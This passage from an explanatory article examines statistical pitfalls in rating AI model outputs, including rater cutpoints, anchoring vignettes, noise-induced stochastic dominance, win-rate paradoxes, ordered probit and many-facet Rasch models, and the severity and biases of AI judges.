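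Evaluators can run a similar check when an objective measure of quality exists. For example, they could compare the ratings given to programs written by A and B that pass the same number of automated tests. If raters who know the models' names give A's programs higher ratings, they may be more lenient with A. But A's programs might be better in ways the tests don't measure, such as being easier to read. Repeating the comparison with the names hidden would help distinguish between these explanations.

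### Anchoring vignettes

Thune and colleagues compared cutpoints in Sweden using a method that King and colleagues developed. Respondents rate themselves and several fictional people, whose short descriptions are called *anchoring vignettes*.

They tried this in 2002 with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, who rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The vignettes described five people without clean drinking water. One supported an opposition candidate who was likely to win and had promised to help, while another couldn't vote and suffered in silence.

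Respondents in China reported having more say than those in Mexico, where voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. The result reversed when their answers were compared with their ratings of the vignettes. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of the vignette character who suffered in silence.

The correction replaces each person's rating of themselves with its position relative to their ratings of the vignettes, which doesn't require a statistical model. With three vignettes there are seven possible positions, from 1 (below the lowest vignette) to 7 (above the highest). Even numbers mean the self-rating ties with a vignette.

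An evaluator could adapt this by mixing a few fixed reference outputs into the outputs that everyone rates. Suppose two raters judge the same answer and three references:

| Rater | Weak reference | Middling reference | Strong reference | Answer | Answer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 (between middling and strong) |
| Lenient | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 (tied with middling) |

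The lenient rater gave the answer a higher rating, but the strict rater placed it higher relative to the references.

King and colleagues' method needs two assumptions. *Response consistency* means each person uses the scale the same way when rating themselves and the vignettes. *Vignette equivalence* means everyone perceives a vignette as showing the same level of whatever the question measures, apart from random error.

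Response consistency should be easier to achieve with AI outputs than in surveys. Survey respondents may judge themselves by different standards than they apply to others, but a rater who doesn't know which outputs are references has no reason to judge them by a different standard.

Vignette equivalence is more doubtful. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* tested both assumptions with data from more than 50,000 people in ten countries and about 4,500 people in another survey. It found encouraging results for response consistency but substantial violations of vignette equivalence between countries and between socioeconomic groups. Equivalence could also fail for reference answers if an expert notices a serious error in one that other raters consider excellent.

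Correcting for differences in cutpoints doesn't always change the conclusions much. Bago d'Uva, van Doorslaer and colleagues used vignettes in Indonesia, India and China to test whether different social groups report health in the same way (*Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?*). They rejected that hypothesis, but correcting for the differences in reporting tended to reduce the estimated disparities only slightly.

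The method also requires more ratings, because every respondent has to judge all the vignettes. King and colleagues offer a statistical model that needs vignette answers from only some respondents. It predicts everyone's cutpoints from characteristics such as age and assumes normally distributed errors. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* develops ways to evaluate and choose vignettes, which could help evaluators pick useful references.

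### Using a reference output as a cutpoint

Reference outputs don't remove all the differences between raters, because a tie means different things to different people. Two outputs tie if a rater puts them in the same category, and some raters have wider categories than others. But if everyone perceives the reference as having the same quality q, we can derive limits that hold for any mix of raters:

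share of A's outputs rated below the reference ≤ F\*_A(q) ≤ share rated no higher than the reference

A is certain to be better than B at some quantiles if A's upper limit is below B's lower limit. With five categories, ties usually make the limits too wide to rank the models. For example, if every rater gave the reference a 3, the limits would be 0.15 and 0.40 for A and 0.23 and 0.52 for B, which overlap.

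Asking raters directly whether each output is better or worse than the reference would avoid the ties. The reference's quality is then a cutpoint that all raters share, and Kaplan and Zhao's theorem applies to the pooled answers. If 40% of A's outputs and 52% of B's were worse than the reference, A would be better at every quantile from 0.40 to 0.52, however strict or lenient the raters were. Each additional reference would add another shared cutpoint.

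King and colleagues tried something similar when they asked respondents to choose the vignette closest to their own situation. This approach worked less well than separate ratings, partly because people found it hard to remember and assess all the vignettes at once. Comparing each output with one reference at a time should be easier.

The harder problem is that a fixed reference responds to only one prompt, so raters would often have to compare responses to different prompts. The evaluator could instead provide a reference response for every prompt. But these references would vary in quality, so the raters' pooled judgments would no longer be based on a single cutpoint, even if all the raters agreed.

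## What the unobserved quality is

Reference outputs can correct for strict and lenient raters, but not for raters who disagree about which of two outputs is better. Suppose one rater gives a limerick a 4 and a sonnet a 2, while another gives the limerick a 2 and the sonnet a 4. No choice of cutpoints can explain both raters' scores with the same latent quality, because the limerick would have to be above the sonnet for the first rater and below it for the second.

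If two raters perceive the same qualities but have different cutpoints, one may give two outputs the same rating while the other rates them differently, but they never rank the outputs in opposite orders. Evaluators can therefore treat any reversed pair as evidence of something other than a difference in strictness.

### How much raters disagree

Even experts with detailed instructions often disagree. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), three professional linguists rated 300 English sentences that AI models had translated into another language and back. They gave each sentence a score from 1 to 5 for how much of the original meaning survived, and most sentences came with a statement of the meaning to look for. Two linguists gave the same score 51% of the time and differed by two points or more 21% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and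 0 for chance agreement, was 0.69.

Agreement between raters can be much lower. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, analyzed 1,182 AI answers in eight Indian languages, each with three raters. The correlation between two raters was 0.36 for whether the language was acceptable, 0.36 for whether the answer contained made-up information, and 0.47 for whether it met requirements that raters could verify. These scales had only two or three options, which lowers correlations even among raters who agree on the order.

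Different cutpoints could explain part of these figures, but they can't explain disagreement when raters compare two outputs directly. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected such comparisons for 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, 25 people judged each of 10 pairs of responses, for a total of 12,500 comparisons. They often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs the answers were spread almost evenly over all the options. Some of that spread comes from people who preferred the same response but differed in how strongly, because the options included strong and weak preferences. The study also collected 18,750 ratings from 1 to 5, again with 25 people per response, which varied similarly.

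In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) distinguish disagreement caused by random mistakes, ambiguous tasks and real differences in perception. They expect more variation when people judge how readable a text is than when they judge whether one sentence follows from another. Yet even on the second task, all five annotators agreed on only 55% to 60% of the items in the datasets the paper examined. Random mistakes don't repeat, so an evaluator can estimate how common they are by asking the same people to rate some outputs again after a delay. A rater who expresses the same unusual preference both times probably has different taste.

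### Quality as a rater perceives it

The latent variable can also be the quality that one rater perceives in one answer to one prompt, rather than a quality that belongs to the answer itself. The latent CDF F\*(x) is then the share of rater, prompt and answer combinations in which perceived quality is at or below x. Kaplan and Zhao's theorems still apply to this distribution, under the same conditions on the cutpoints.

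The conclusions mean something different, however. 10% of C's ratings were 1s, which could be because everyone gives a 1 to the same tenth of its outputs, or because a tenth of raters give a 1 to each output. A company could fix the bad outputs in the first case, but in the second there is no output that most people dislike. We can tell these cases apart only with repeated ratings of the same outputs.

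Comparing distributions can also hide strong preferences. If half of the raters love model A's style and dislike model B's, and the other half feel the opposite way, the two models have identical distributions of perceived quality even though every rater has a clear favorite.

The result also depends on who the raters are. If A dominates among experts and among novices, it dominates in any mix of the two, because mixing the groups averages their CDFs. But dominating in the mix doesn't guarantee that A dominates in either group.

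### Random errors preserve dominance

Now suppose outputs do have a true quality, which raters perceive with random errors. Let p_j(q) be the probability that an output of true quality q gets a rating of j or lower. Then F_A(j) is the average of p_j(q) over A's outputs, and F_B(j) is the average over B's.

If better outputs are never more likely to get low ratings, p_j(q) never rises with q. If the same p_j also applies to both models and A dominates B in true quality, then F_A(j) ≤ F_B(j) at every category j. So a violation of this ordinal dominance still rules out A dominating B in true quality, however noisy the raters are, as long as they are equally noisy about both models.

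Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, note the same fact for noise that is added to quality and independent of it. Their main result is that the converse is false, because adding noise can create dominance that wasn't there before.

### How noise creates dominance

In an invented example, a steady model's outputs all have a quality of 0, while a risky model's outputs have a quality of 2 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Neither model dominates the other, because the risky model's outputs are usually better but its worst outputs are worse.

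Let raters perceive each output's quality plus an error from a Laplace distribution with scale 2. This distribution has a sharp peak at 0 and thicker tails than a bell curve, and the average size of an error is 2. With cutpoints at −3, −0.5, 1 and 3, the ordinal CDFs are:

| Model | F(1) | F(2) | F(3) | F(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, without errors | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Steady, without errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
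| Risky, with errors | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Steady, with errors | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.89 |

When raters make no errors, the second cutpoint reveals the risky model's bad outputs. When they do make errors, the risky model ordinally dominates the steady one, and its perceived quality dominates at every level, not only at these four cutpoints. This is because raters often mistake the steady model's mediocre outputs for terrible ones but rarely make that mistake with an output of quality 2. The difference in error rates outweighs the risky model's few outputs that really are worse.

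Smaller errors are enough to do this. With Laplace errors of scale b, the risky model's perceived quality has dominance whenever

0.1·e^(1/b) + 0.9·e^(−2/b) ≤ 1

which is true for any b above about 0.44. The same inequality decides whether the risky model keeps its higher average under Bond and Lang's left-skewing transformation, −e^(−kX), with k = 1/b. If half of the outputs come from each model, errors at that threshold still leave a correlation of about 0.75 between two raters' perceptions. The linguists who rated translations for Burkert and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.71. So in this example, raters need not be careless for the problem to arise.

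### The general theorem

Let X and Y be the qualities of two models' outputs. Pomatto and colleagues prove that if X has the higher average, there is some noise Z, independent of both, such that X + Z dominates Y + Z. Adding more independent noise preserves the dominance. Conversely, noise with a finite average can create dominance only for the model with the higher average.

The idea behind the proof is that the difference between two averages equals the total area between the CDFs:

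E[X] − E[Y] = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) dt

Here E means the average. If X's average is higher, the net area between the curves is positive, even if they cross. Adding noise replaces the gap between the curves at each level with a weighted average of the gaps at all levels. When the noise is spread widely enough, the weights are nearly equal, so this average is positive too.

Making this work at every level, including the extremes, is the hard part. Noise with a maximum size generally fails, because the model with the single worst or best possible output still has it after the noise is added. Normal noise generally fails too, because its tails are too thin. Pomatto and colleagues therefore combine a normal distribution with a rare extra component that has thicker tails.

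This requirement matters less for ratings. If the errors in the example were normal with a standard deviation of 2, the curves would still cross, but at a quality of about −9.3. Raters would perceive only about two in a million of the steady model's outputs as worse than that. None of the four cutpoints on a five-point scale is likely to be that low, so normal errors can create ordinal dominance too.

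The amount of noise needed for dominance depends on how far apart the averages are. Pomatto and colleagues give the example of a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability. The bet dominates not betting once a person also faces a background risk, constructed by their method, with a standard deviation of $3,525. Their method works for any pair of bets, but it doesn't produce the smallest risk that would be enough. For this bet, a Laplace risk with a standard deviation of about $85 is enough.

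The theorem is about average quality on the scale where the noise is additive, and nobody knows which scale that is for AI outputs. On another scale, the same noise might be larger for good outputs than for bad ones, and the other model might have the higher average.

### Claims about a model's worst outputs

Noise is most misleading at the low end. In the example, the steady model has a higher 0.05 quantile of true quality than the risky one (0 versus −1) but a lower 0.05 quantile of perceived quality (−4.6 versus −3.2). An evaluator who wanted to avoid bad outputs and chose the model with fewer 1s would wrongly choose the risky model.

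A received fewer 1s than B (4% against 8%), but this may be because A's typical outputs are better and raters seldom mistake them for terrible ones. If raters are equally noisy about both models, the ratings still establish that A is truly better at some quantile. They don't establish which quantile, because an error in perceiving quality affects a rating exactly as a shifted cutpoint would.

Repeated ratings help, but the evaluator may need many of them. Suppose 25 people rate each output in the example and the evaluator keeps only the median rating. The share of outputs with a median of 1 or 2 would be 9% for the risky model and 13% for the steady one, which is still the wrong order. With 101 people per output, the shares would be 10% and 1%. The errors in the example are large, so an evaluator with more accurate raters would need fewer ratings per output.

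Adding raters doesn't correct errors they all share. If a confident but false answer fools most people, its median rating will be high no matter how many people rate it. In such cases, experts or automatic checks are a better way to find a model's worst outputs.

### Noise that differs between models

Raters may also be less consistent about one model than another, for instance because its answers are longer or more technical. This can make that model's quality look more variable than it is. When raters' errors are independent of quality, the variance of perceived quality is the true variance plus the variance of the errors.

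Under the normal curves fitted earlier, perceived quality has a variance of 1 for A and 2.53 for C. If errors account for 0.3 of A's variance, its true variance is 0.7. C's true variance could also be 0.7 if its error variance were 1.83. C would then get more 1s and more 5s than A only because raters are less sure how good its outputs are.

An evaluator can check this explanation by having two people rate each output. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their perceptions is the variance in true quality divided by the total variance. If noise explained all of C's extra spread, this correlation would be 0.70 for A and 0.28 for C. Similar correlations for the two models would suggest that C's true quality varies more.

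The result that dominance survives random errors also need not hold when the noise is unequal. A model that is slightly better throughout can get more 1s than its rival if its ratings are much noisier. So when ratings violate ordinal dominance, one model may still dominate in true quality.

### Dominance and winning on the same prompt

In many evaluations, raters judge which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The dominant model can lose most of these comparisons even if raters make no errors. In the example that introduced dominance, the dominant model scored 4, 6 and 8 on three prompts, but it lost on the first two to a model that scored 5, 7 and 2.

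The result changes again if the answers being compared can come from different prompts. The dominant model's answer is then better in six of the nine possible pairs. Dominance guarantees that a model wins at least as often as it loses when answers are paired at random, but not when they are paired by prompt. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) credits the result for random pairs to Fishburn.

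Statisticians call this conflict Hand's paradox, which *Detecting and Understanding the Difference between Natural Mediation Effects* (2024) traces to a 1992 paper by Hand. It worries medical researchers because each patient usually gets only one treatment. As *Who's Winning?* (2026) explains, a trial can estimate how often a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one, but it generally can't estimate how often treatment makes a patient better off than they would have been without it. According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), the two measures are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as a treatment that helps everyone by the same amount. AI evaluation is easier in this respect because both models can answer every prompt.

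If an evaluator has only the separate distributions of ratings, the formulas in *Sharp bounds on the relative treatment effect for ordinal outcomes* (Lu, Zhang and Ding, 2019) limit the possible results on matched prompts. For A and B, the share of prompts on which A gets the higher rating, minus the share on which B does, can be anything from −0.21 to 0.59. At the lower limit, B gets the higher rating on 58% of prompts, A on 37%, and they tie on 5%, even though A has ordinal dominance. If the models' ratings were unrelated across prompts, A would get the higher rating on 45% of prompts and B on 30%.

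Lu and colleagues suggest using the unrelated case as the lower limit in practice, because results for the same patient are unlikely to be negatively related. Similarly, a hard prompt probably lowers both models' quality, but a positive correlation isn't enough to justify that limit. Suppose model T answers 100 prompts, with qualities from 1 to 100. Model S scores 100.1 on the prompt where T scores 1, and 0.9 less than T on every other prompt. S has dominance over T but loses on 99 of the prompts, even though the rank correlation between their qualities is 0.94.

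Which comparison to use depends on the decision. Someone who will rely on one model for everything may care how often its answers fall below an acceptable level, and dominance compares the models at every such level at once. If they can choose a model for each prompt, they need to know which one does better on that prompt. When the margin of victory is irrelevant, as in some games, *Conditional Precedence Orders for Stochastic Comparison of Random Variables* (2021) recommends comparing the chances of winning.

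A win rate counts a tiny improvement as much as a huge one. Dominance treats all prompts as interchangeable, so a superb answer about holiday plans can make up for a worse answer about medication. If some prompts matter more, the evaluator should analyze them separately.

Win rates from random pairings can form a cycle, whereas dominance can't. For example, if model A has qualities of 2, 4 and 9, model B has 1, 6 and 8, and model C has 3, 5 and 7, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in five of nine pairings. No model dominates another, so comparing their distributions leaves all three unranked.

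### Quality with several dimensions

Raters may rank the same answers differently because they care about different things. Suppose one answer scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for style, and another scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for style. A rater who uses a weighted average of the two scores will prefer the more accurate answer only if accuracy gets more than 60% of the weight. An answer has a single latent quality for all raters only if they weigh the dimensions in much the same way.

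A model can do well on one dimension of quality and poorly on another. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models, in 82 configurations, on translation and on spotting grammatical errors, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.56. OpenAI's GPT-5 family was among the best at translation but weak at grammar, while Mistral's models were among the worst at translation but in the upper half at grammar. This is partly why the benchmark reports the two tasks separately.

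The number of dimensions raters use is hard to infer from their ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues measure it with a number that is 1 if all raters' scores move together and rises as the scores diverge. With three raters, it can't exceed 3. If the raters' scores have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of r, it equals 3/(1 + 2r²), which is about 2.4 for a correlation of 0.36. But independent random errors also lower correlations, so a high value could mean that raters use several standards or that they are careless.

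An evaluator who asks for separate ratings of accuracy and style doesn't have to impose one set of weights on them, and can instead require a model to be ahead on every dimension. Each rating still reflects perceived quality, so all the problems described above still apply.

### The choice of prompts

The mix of prompts can also determine which model looks better. Suppose model A gives unacceptable answers to 10% of coding questions and 40% of other questions, while model B gives unacceptable answers to 30% of both. If half of the prompts are about coding, A fails on 25% of prompts and B on 30%. If only a fifth are about coding, A fails on 34% and B still fails on 30%, so the ranking reverses. A has the lower failure rate only when coding questions make up more than a third of the prompts.

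This problem disappears only if one model dominates the other on every type of prompt, because it then dominates on any mix of them. Otherwise, a claim about which model is better applies to a particular mix of prompts.

Selecting prompts for difficulty can favor some models by accident. The linguists who wrote the sentences for M-GATE's grammar test checked them against five AI models as they wrote, and the test includes only sentences that at least two of the five got wrong. This lowered those five models' scores. When Burkert and colleagues kept only sentences that would have qualified without a given company's model, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the rest, and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best model scored only 0.36. The scores of Google's and OpenAI's models barely changed, although the five included one from each company.

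The same could happen in a human evaluation if developers collect prompts on which their current model does badly and then use them to compare it with a new one. The new model would look better even if the two were equally good, since nobody selected the prompts for its mistakes. A random sample of users' prompts avoids this, and reporting results for each type of prompt lets readers weight the types to match their own use.

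## Models of the rating process that assume more

Analyzing each rater separately takes hundreds of ratings per rater, and few evaluations have that many. Statistical models of the rating process can work with far fewer because they assume a shape for latent quality, a simple form for the differences between raters, or both. These assumptions may be reasonable, but some conclusions then come from them rather than from the ratings.

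### The ordered probit

The *ordered probit* is a cumulative link model with a normal curve. If model i's latent quality has mean m_i and standard deviation s_i, its ordinal CDF is

F_i(j) = Φ((c_j − m_i)/s_i)

where Φ is the standard normal CDF. The *ordered logit* uses a logistic curve instead. Wieditz (2024), in *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models*, notes that any other curve is possible too, such as one with thick tails if extreme ratings seem likely.

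The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every mean and cutpoint leaves the shares unchanged, and so does doubling every mean, cutpoint and standard deviation. Researchers therefore fix one model as a reference, for example by giving A a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The simplest version gives every model the same standard deviation, which builds in latent dominance for whichever has the higher mean. To see whether this fits the invented models, convert each share into a normal score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share below it:

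| Model | c_1 | c_2 | c_3 | c_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.75 | −1.04 | −0.25 | 0.67 |
| B | −1.41 | −0.74 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| C | −1.28 | −0.77 | −0.31 | 0.25 |

If the standard deviations are equal, the gap between two rows should be the same at every cutpoint. B's scores are about 0.3 above A's throughout, so the model fits well and estimates B's mean to be about 0.3 below A's. C's scores start about 0.5 above A's and end about 0.4 below them, so no single shift in the mean can fit them.

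The software would still produce a ranking. With equal numbers of ratings, it would put C about 0.09 ahead of A, which means C is better at every quantile. This is false, because C has more 1s than A. The fitted model also predicts that about 8% of A's ratings and 6% of C's will be 1s, when the true figures are 4% and 10%. With only 100 ratings per model in the same proportions, a standard test of fit would reject the equal-variance model.

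The unequal-variance, or *heteroskedastic*, version estimates a standard deviation for each model and no longer assumes dominance. For C, it gives the normal curve fitted earlier, with a standard deviation of 1.59. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) uses this version to put groups from different cultures on a common scale, with one group's standard deviation fixed at 1. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) point out that methods that treat ratings as ordinary numbers can't handle such differences in spread and sometimes can't detect them.

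### What a good fit can and cannot show

Rating two AI models on J categories gives 2(J − 1) independent shares. The unequal-variance probit uses them to fit J − 1 cutpoints, one mean and one standard deviation, which leaves J − 3 shares to check the fit. That is two with five categories and none with three, which is why Bond and Lang's test for common cutpoints needed at least four. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) notes that the shares in the first two categories are enough to identify how the spread varies, however many categories there are.

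The check can reveal that two models don't both have normal curves on the same scale with the same cutpoints. But several important departures leave the fit unchanged:

- Raters might be stricter with B by the same amount at every cutpoint, which only lowers B's estimated mean.
- Raters might place their cutpoints closer together for C. Dividing the distances between them by 1.59 has the same effect as multiplying C's standard deviation by 1.59.
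- Quality might have an unexpected shape inside a category, as in the earlier example where B's 5s were all better than anything A produced.
- The scale itself might be different. Bond and Lang's lognormal transformation changes the average quality of each model without changing a single predicted rating.

Blind rating by the same people makes the first two unlikely but doesn't address the other two. Kaplan and Zhao need the same kind of restriction on cutpoints, so the ordered probit's extra assumption is the shape of the latent distribution.

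### Adding the raters

The *many-facet Rasch model* gives every rater a severity. Linacre developed it in 1989, and it is widely used for exams that people grade. For one rating, let θ be the output's quality, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of the criterion (such as accuracy or style), and τ_k the step from category k − 1 to category k. Then

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ_k

P_k is the probability of a rating of k. The unit of this scale is the *logit*. If θ is 1, ρ is 0.5, δ is 0.2 and τ_4 is 0.3, the right-hand side is 0, so the rater is equally likely to give a 3 or a 4. For a lenient rater with a severity ρ of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so a 4 is about 2.7 times as likely as a 3.

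A step is the point where two neighboring ratings are equally likely. Unlike cutpoints, which are always in order, estimated steps can be out of order. This happens when people rarely use a category in the middle of the scale, and it suggests that the category isn't working as intended.

The *graded response model* describes ratings with cutpoints instead of steps:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

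Here β_k is the cutpoint for reaching category k, and α measures how sharply the ratings respond to quality. When α is small, the ratings are noisy. Both models belong to *item response theory*, a family of methods that test designers use to estimate ability and question difficulty together.

### When adjusting for severity changes the leader

Take the lenient and strict raters whose ratings of A and B, averaged together, gave the original table. The lenient rater's average is 3.94 for A and 3.65 for B. The strict rater's is 3.38 for A and 3.05 for B. Now suppose the strict rater happened to judge 80% of A's outputs and only 20% of B's, with the lenient rater judging the rest. The raw averages are

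A: 0.8 × 3.38 + 0.2 × 3.94 = 3.49

B: 0.2 × 3.05 + 0.8 × 3.65 = 3.53

B leads, although both raters gave A the higher average. To apply the Rasch model, calculate the log-odds of each rating against the one below it:

| Model and rater | 2 against 1 | 3 against 2 | 4 against 3 | 5 against 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| A, strict | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.19 | −0.85 | 0.23 |
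| B, lenient | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.47 |
| B, strict | 0.46 | 0.49 | −0.10 | −1.03 | −0.05 |

For a given rater, severity and steps cancel when we subtract B's row from A's. A's lead is 0.25 logits with the lenient rater and 0.28 with the strict one. When we compare the two raters on the same model, quality cancels instead, and the strict rater is about 0.5 logits more severe. Software would weight the steps differently but give nearly the same answers. After the adjustment, A leads by about 0.26 logits, so its odds of getting the higher of two neighboring ratings are about 30% higher than B's.

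The adjustment works because each rater judged both models. If the strict rater had judged only A and the lenient rater only B, the ratings would determine only each model's quality minus its rater's severity. The same ratings could arise because A is better and its rater strict, or because A is worse and its rater lenient. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) stress this need for *linkage*, or enough overlap in what different raters judge.

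Adjusting for rater severity is unnecessary if every rater judges the same share of each model's outputs. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters each scored all 148 submissions in a study of creative teams. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, but adjusting for severity left the team scores unchanged.

Even in the lopsided example, comparing the models separately for each rater would have put A ahead without a Rasch model. The Rasch model is more useful when no rater has judged both of the models being compared, but a third model links them. Suppose one rater's ratings put model X ahead of Y by 0.4 logits, and another's put Y ahead of Z by 0.3. Under the Rasch model, X leads Z by 0.7 logits. Without assuming a shape, we could rank X above Z only at some quantiles, such as those where the first rater's ratings put X above Y and the second rater's put Y above Z.

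### What additive severity assumes

Severity enters the equation as a single number, so a stricter rater is stricter by the same amount at every step. But the strict invented rater is 0.3 to 0.6 logits more severe at the first three steps and more than 0.8 at the last, because this rater is especially reluctant to give 5s. With enough ratings, an evaluator can detect such a pattern and give each rater separate steps, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do. Separate steps also capture raters who avoid both ends of the scale.

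According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), some newer versions let raters differ in consistency as well as severity, but commonly still assume that quality follows a standard normal distribution. According to the same paper, raters' behavior can also change during an assessment, and a rating can depend on what the rater judged before it.

If one rater favors A more than the others do, A's lead will differ between raters, but a bias that all raters share will not cause such a difference.

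The comparison also depends on whether the rating model gives a θ to each AI model or to each output. If each AI model has a single θ, the AI model with the higher θ has ordinal dominance by assumption, just as in the equal-variance probit. If each output has its own θ, the distributions can cross, but the evaluator then usually averages the θs, and an average in logits depends on the scale like any other average. The estimated θ is also infinite for any output that gets only top ratings, unless the analyst adds an assumption such as a normal prior.

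### Two claims about changed rankings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed OpenAI's set of 6,312 ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models, from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. T5 had the highest raw average of the AI systems. After the analysis adjusted for raters' severity and their tendency to use the middle of the scale, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries that people had written.

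Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw ranking misrepresented the models because some had lenient raters and others had harsh ones, but their design makes this hard to establish. They fitted a separate Rasch model for each source after failing to estimate a version that included all the sources at once. In separate fits, a weak model with normal raters can look the same as a normal model with strict raters, unless something ties the scales together. Most raters also judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so differences in severity should largely have canceled in the raw averages. The new ranking might come from the separate scales or from how the Rasch model stretches ratings near the top, where many of them were. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

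Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, argue more broadly that leaderboards can't correct for biased judges by collecting more comparisons, because more data makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias. This part of the argument is sound. If a judge always favors longer answers, that preference will still affect the estimate however many comparisons are collected.

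One model combines a many-facet Rasch model for scores with a similar one for choices between two answers. It was fitted to data from MT-Bench, a test in which the language model GPT-4 judges chatbots' answers. The estimated preference for longer answers was 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268. The estimated effect of an answer's position was −0.165, but the printed interval, from −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero. The judge's estimated preference for models from its own provider was 0.411, with no interval given.

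The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, so they ordered about 10% of pairs differently, which is a real difference but far from a reversal of the ranking. The "systematic inversions" that the paper mentions come from earlier work it cites on a separate mistake, treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced.

It is also unclear whether the corrected ranking is better. Models from GPT-4's provider might win more often because the judge favors them or because they are better, and other judges are needed to tell which. Katoch and colleagues also report that models from the judge's own provider moved up the most, which is puzzling because removing a bias in their favor should move them down. In simulations with 30 models, their method recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than simple averages did, especially when some models met more opponents than others.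 Simulations can show that a correction works when its assumptions are true, but they can't show whether those assumptions are true of MT-Bench.

### AI judges as raters

Researchers have also applied these models to AI raters, which can differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian student essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 below. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in scores doesn't affect a correlation.

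A new version of a judge model can score as differently from the old version as a different rater would. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the scores of the same essays by 133 points on average. An evaluator who tested an old model with the first judge and a new model with the second could easily mistake this drop for a decline in quality.

A single severity number wasn't always enough to describe these judges. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each graded by two trained people. The AI judges were harsher towards better essays on two sets, showed no such pattern on a third, and were harsher towards worse essays on the fourth. Subtracting a constant can't correct a severity that changes with quality. In the Brazilian data, subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, only reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160.

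Severity mattered less for comparisons. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by their agreement with people, then adjusted for severity and ranked them again. Sixteen pairs changed places, but the largest change was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could have missed smaller effects, and it compared judges rather than the essays' authors.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared AI raters with people on hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. For 70 reference comments, they fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from people's ratings, then estimated the severity of nine AI models. All nine called comments hateful more readily than the median person did.

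They then tested whether a single severity could describe each AI model across all questions. Of 90 combinations of AI model and question, 30 differed significantly from the additive model's predictions. The AI models applied the general label "hate speech" more often than expected but were generally less likely to label a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence. On a larger set of comments, severity also depended on the targeted group in 82 of 126 combinations.

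The AI models' steps were badly out of order for three of the most serious questions, on dehumanization, violence and genocide. Agreement between the models didn't reveal this. For example, Krippendorff's alpha was fairly high on the violence question, at 0.758. Sachdeva and Boudol work in a tradition that responds to such misfit by repairing the questions or merging categories, instead of choosing a more flexible model.

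In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used the graded response model to test seven AI judges. They gave each judge four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. Each version has its own cutpoints and α, but each output's quality is the same across all four. They measured how much the wording changes the results, and they calculated a reliability, which is the fraction of the variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error.

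No judge met both of the study's standards on every criterion. Judges of images had reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, but their results were very sensitive to wording. Judges of whether a chatbot's reply was understandable had reliabilities of only 0.34 to 0.53. High reliability means that a judge's scores consistently reflect something, but that may not be the quality people care about. On image tasks, the correlations between the judges' scores and people's were close to zero.

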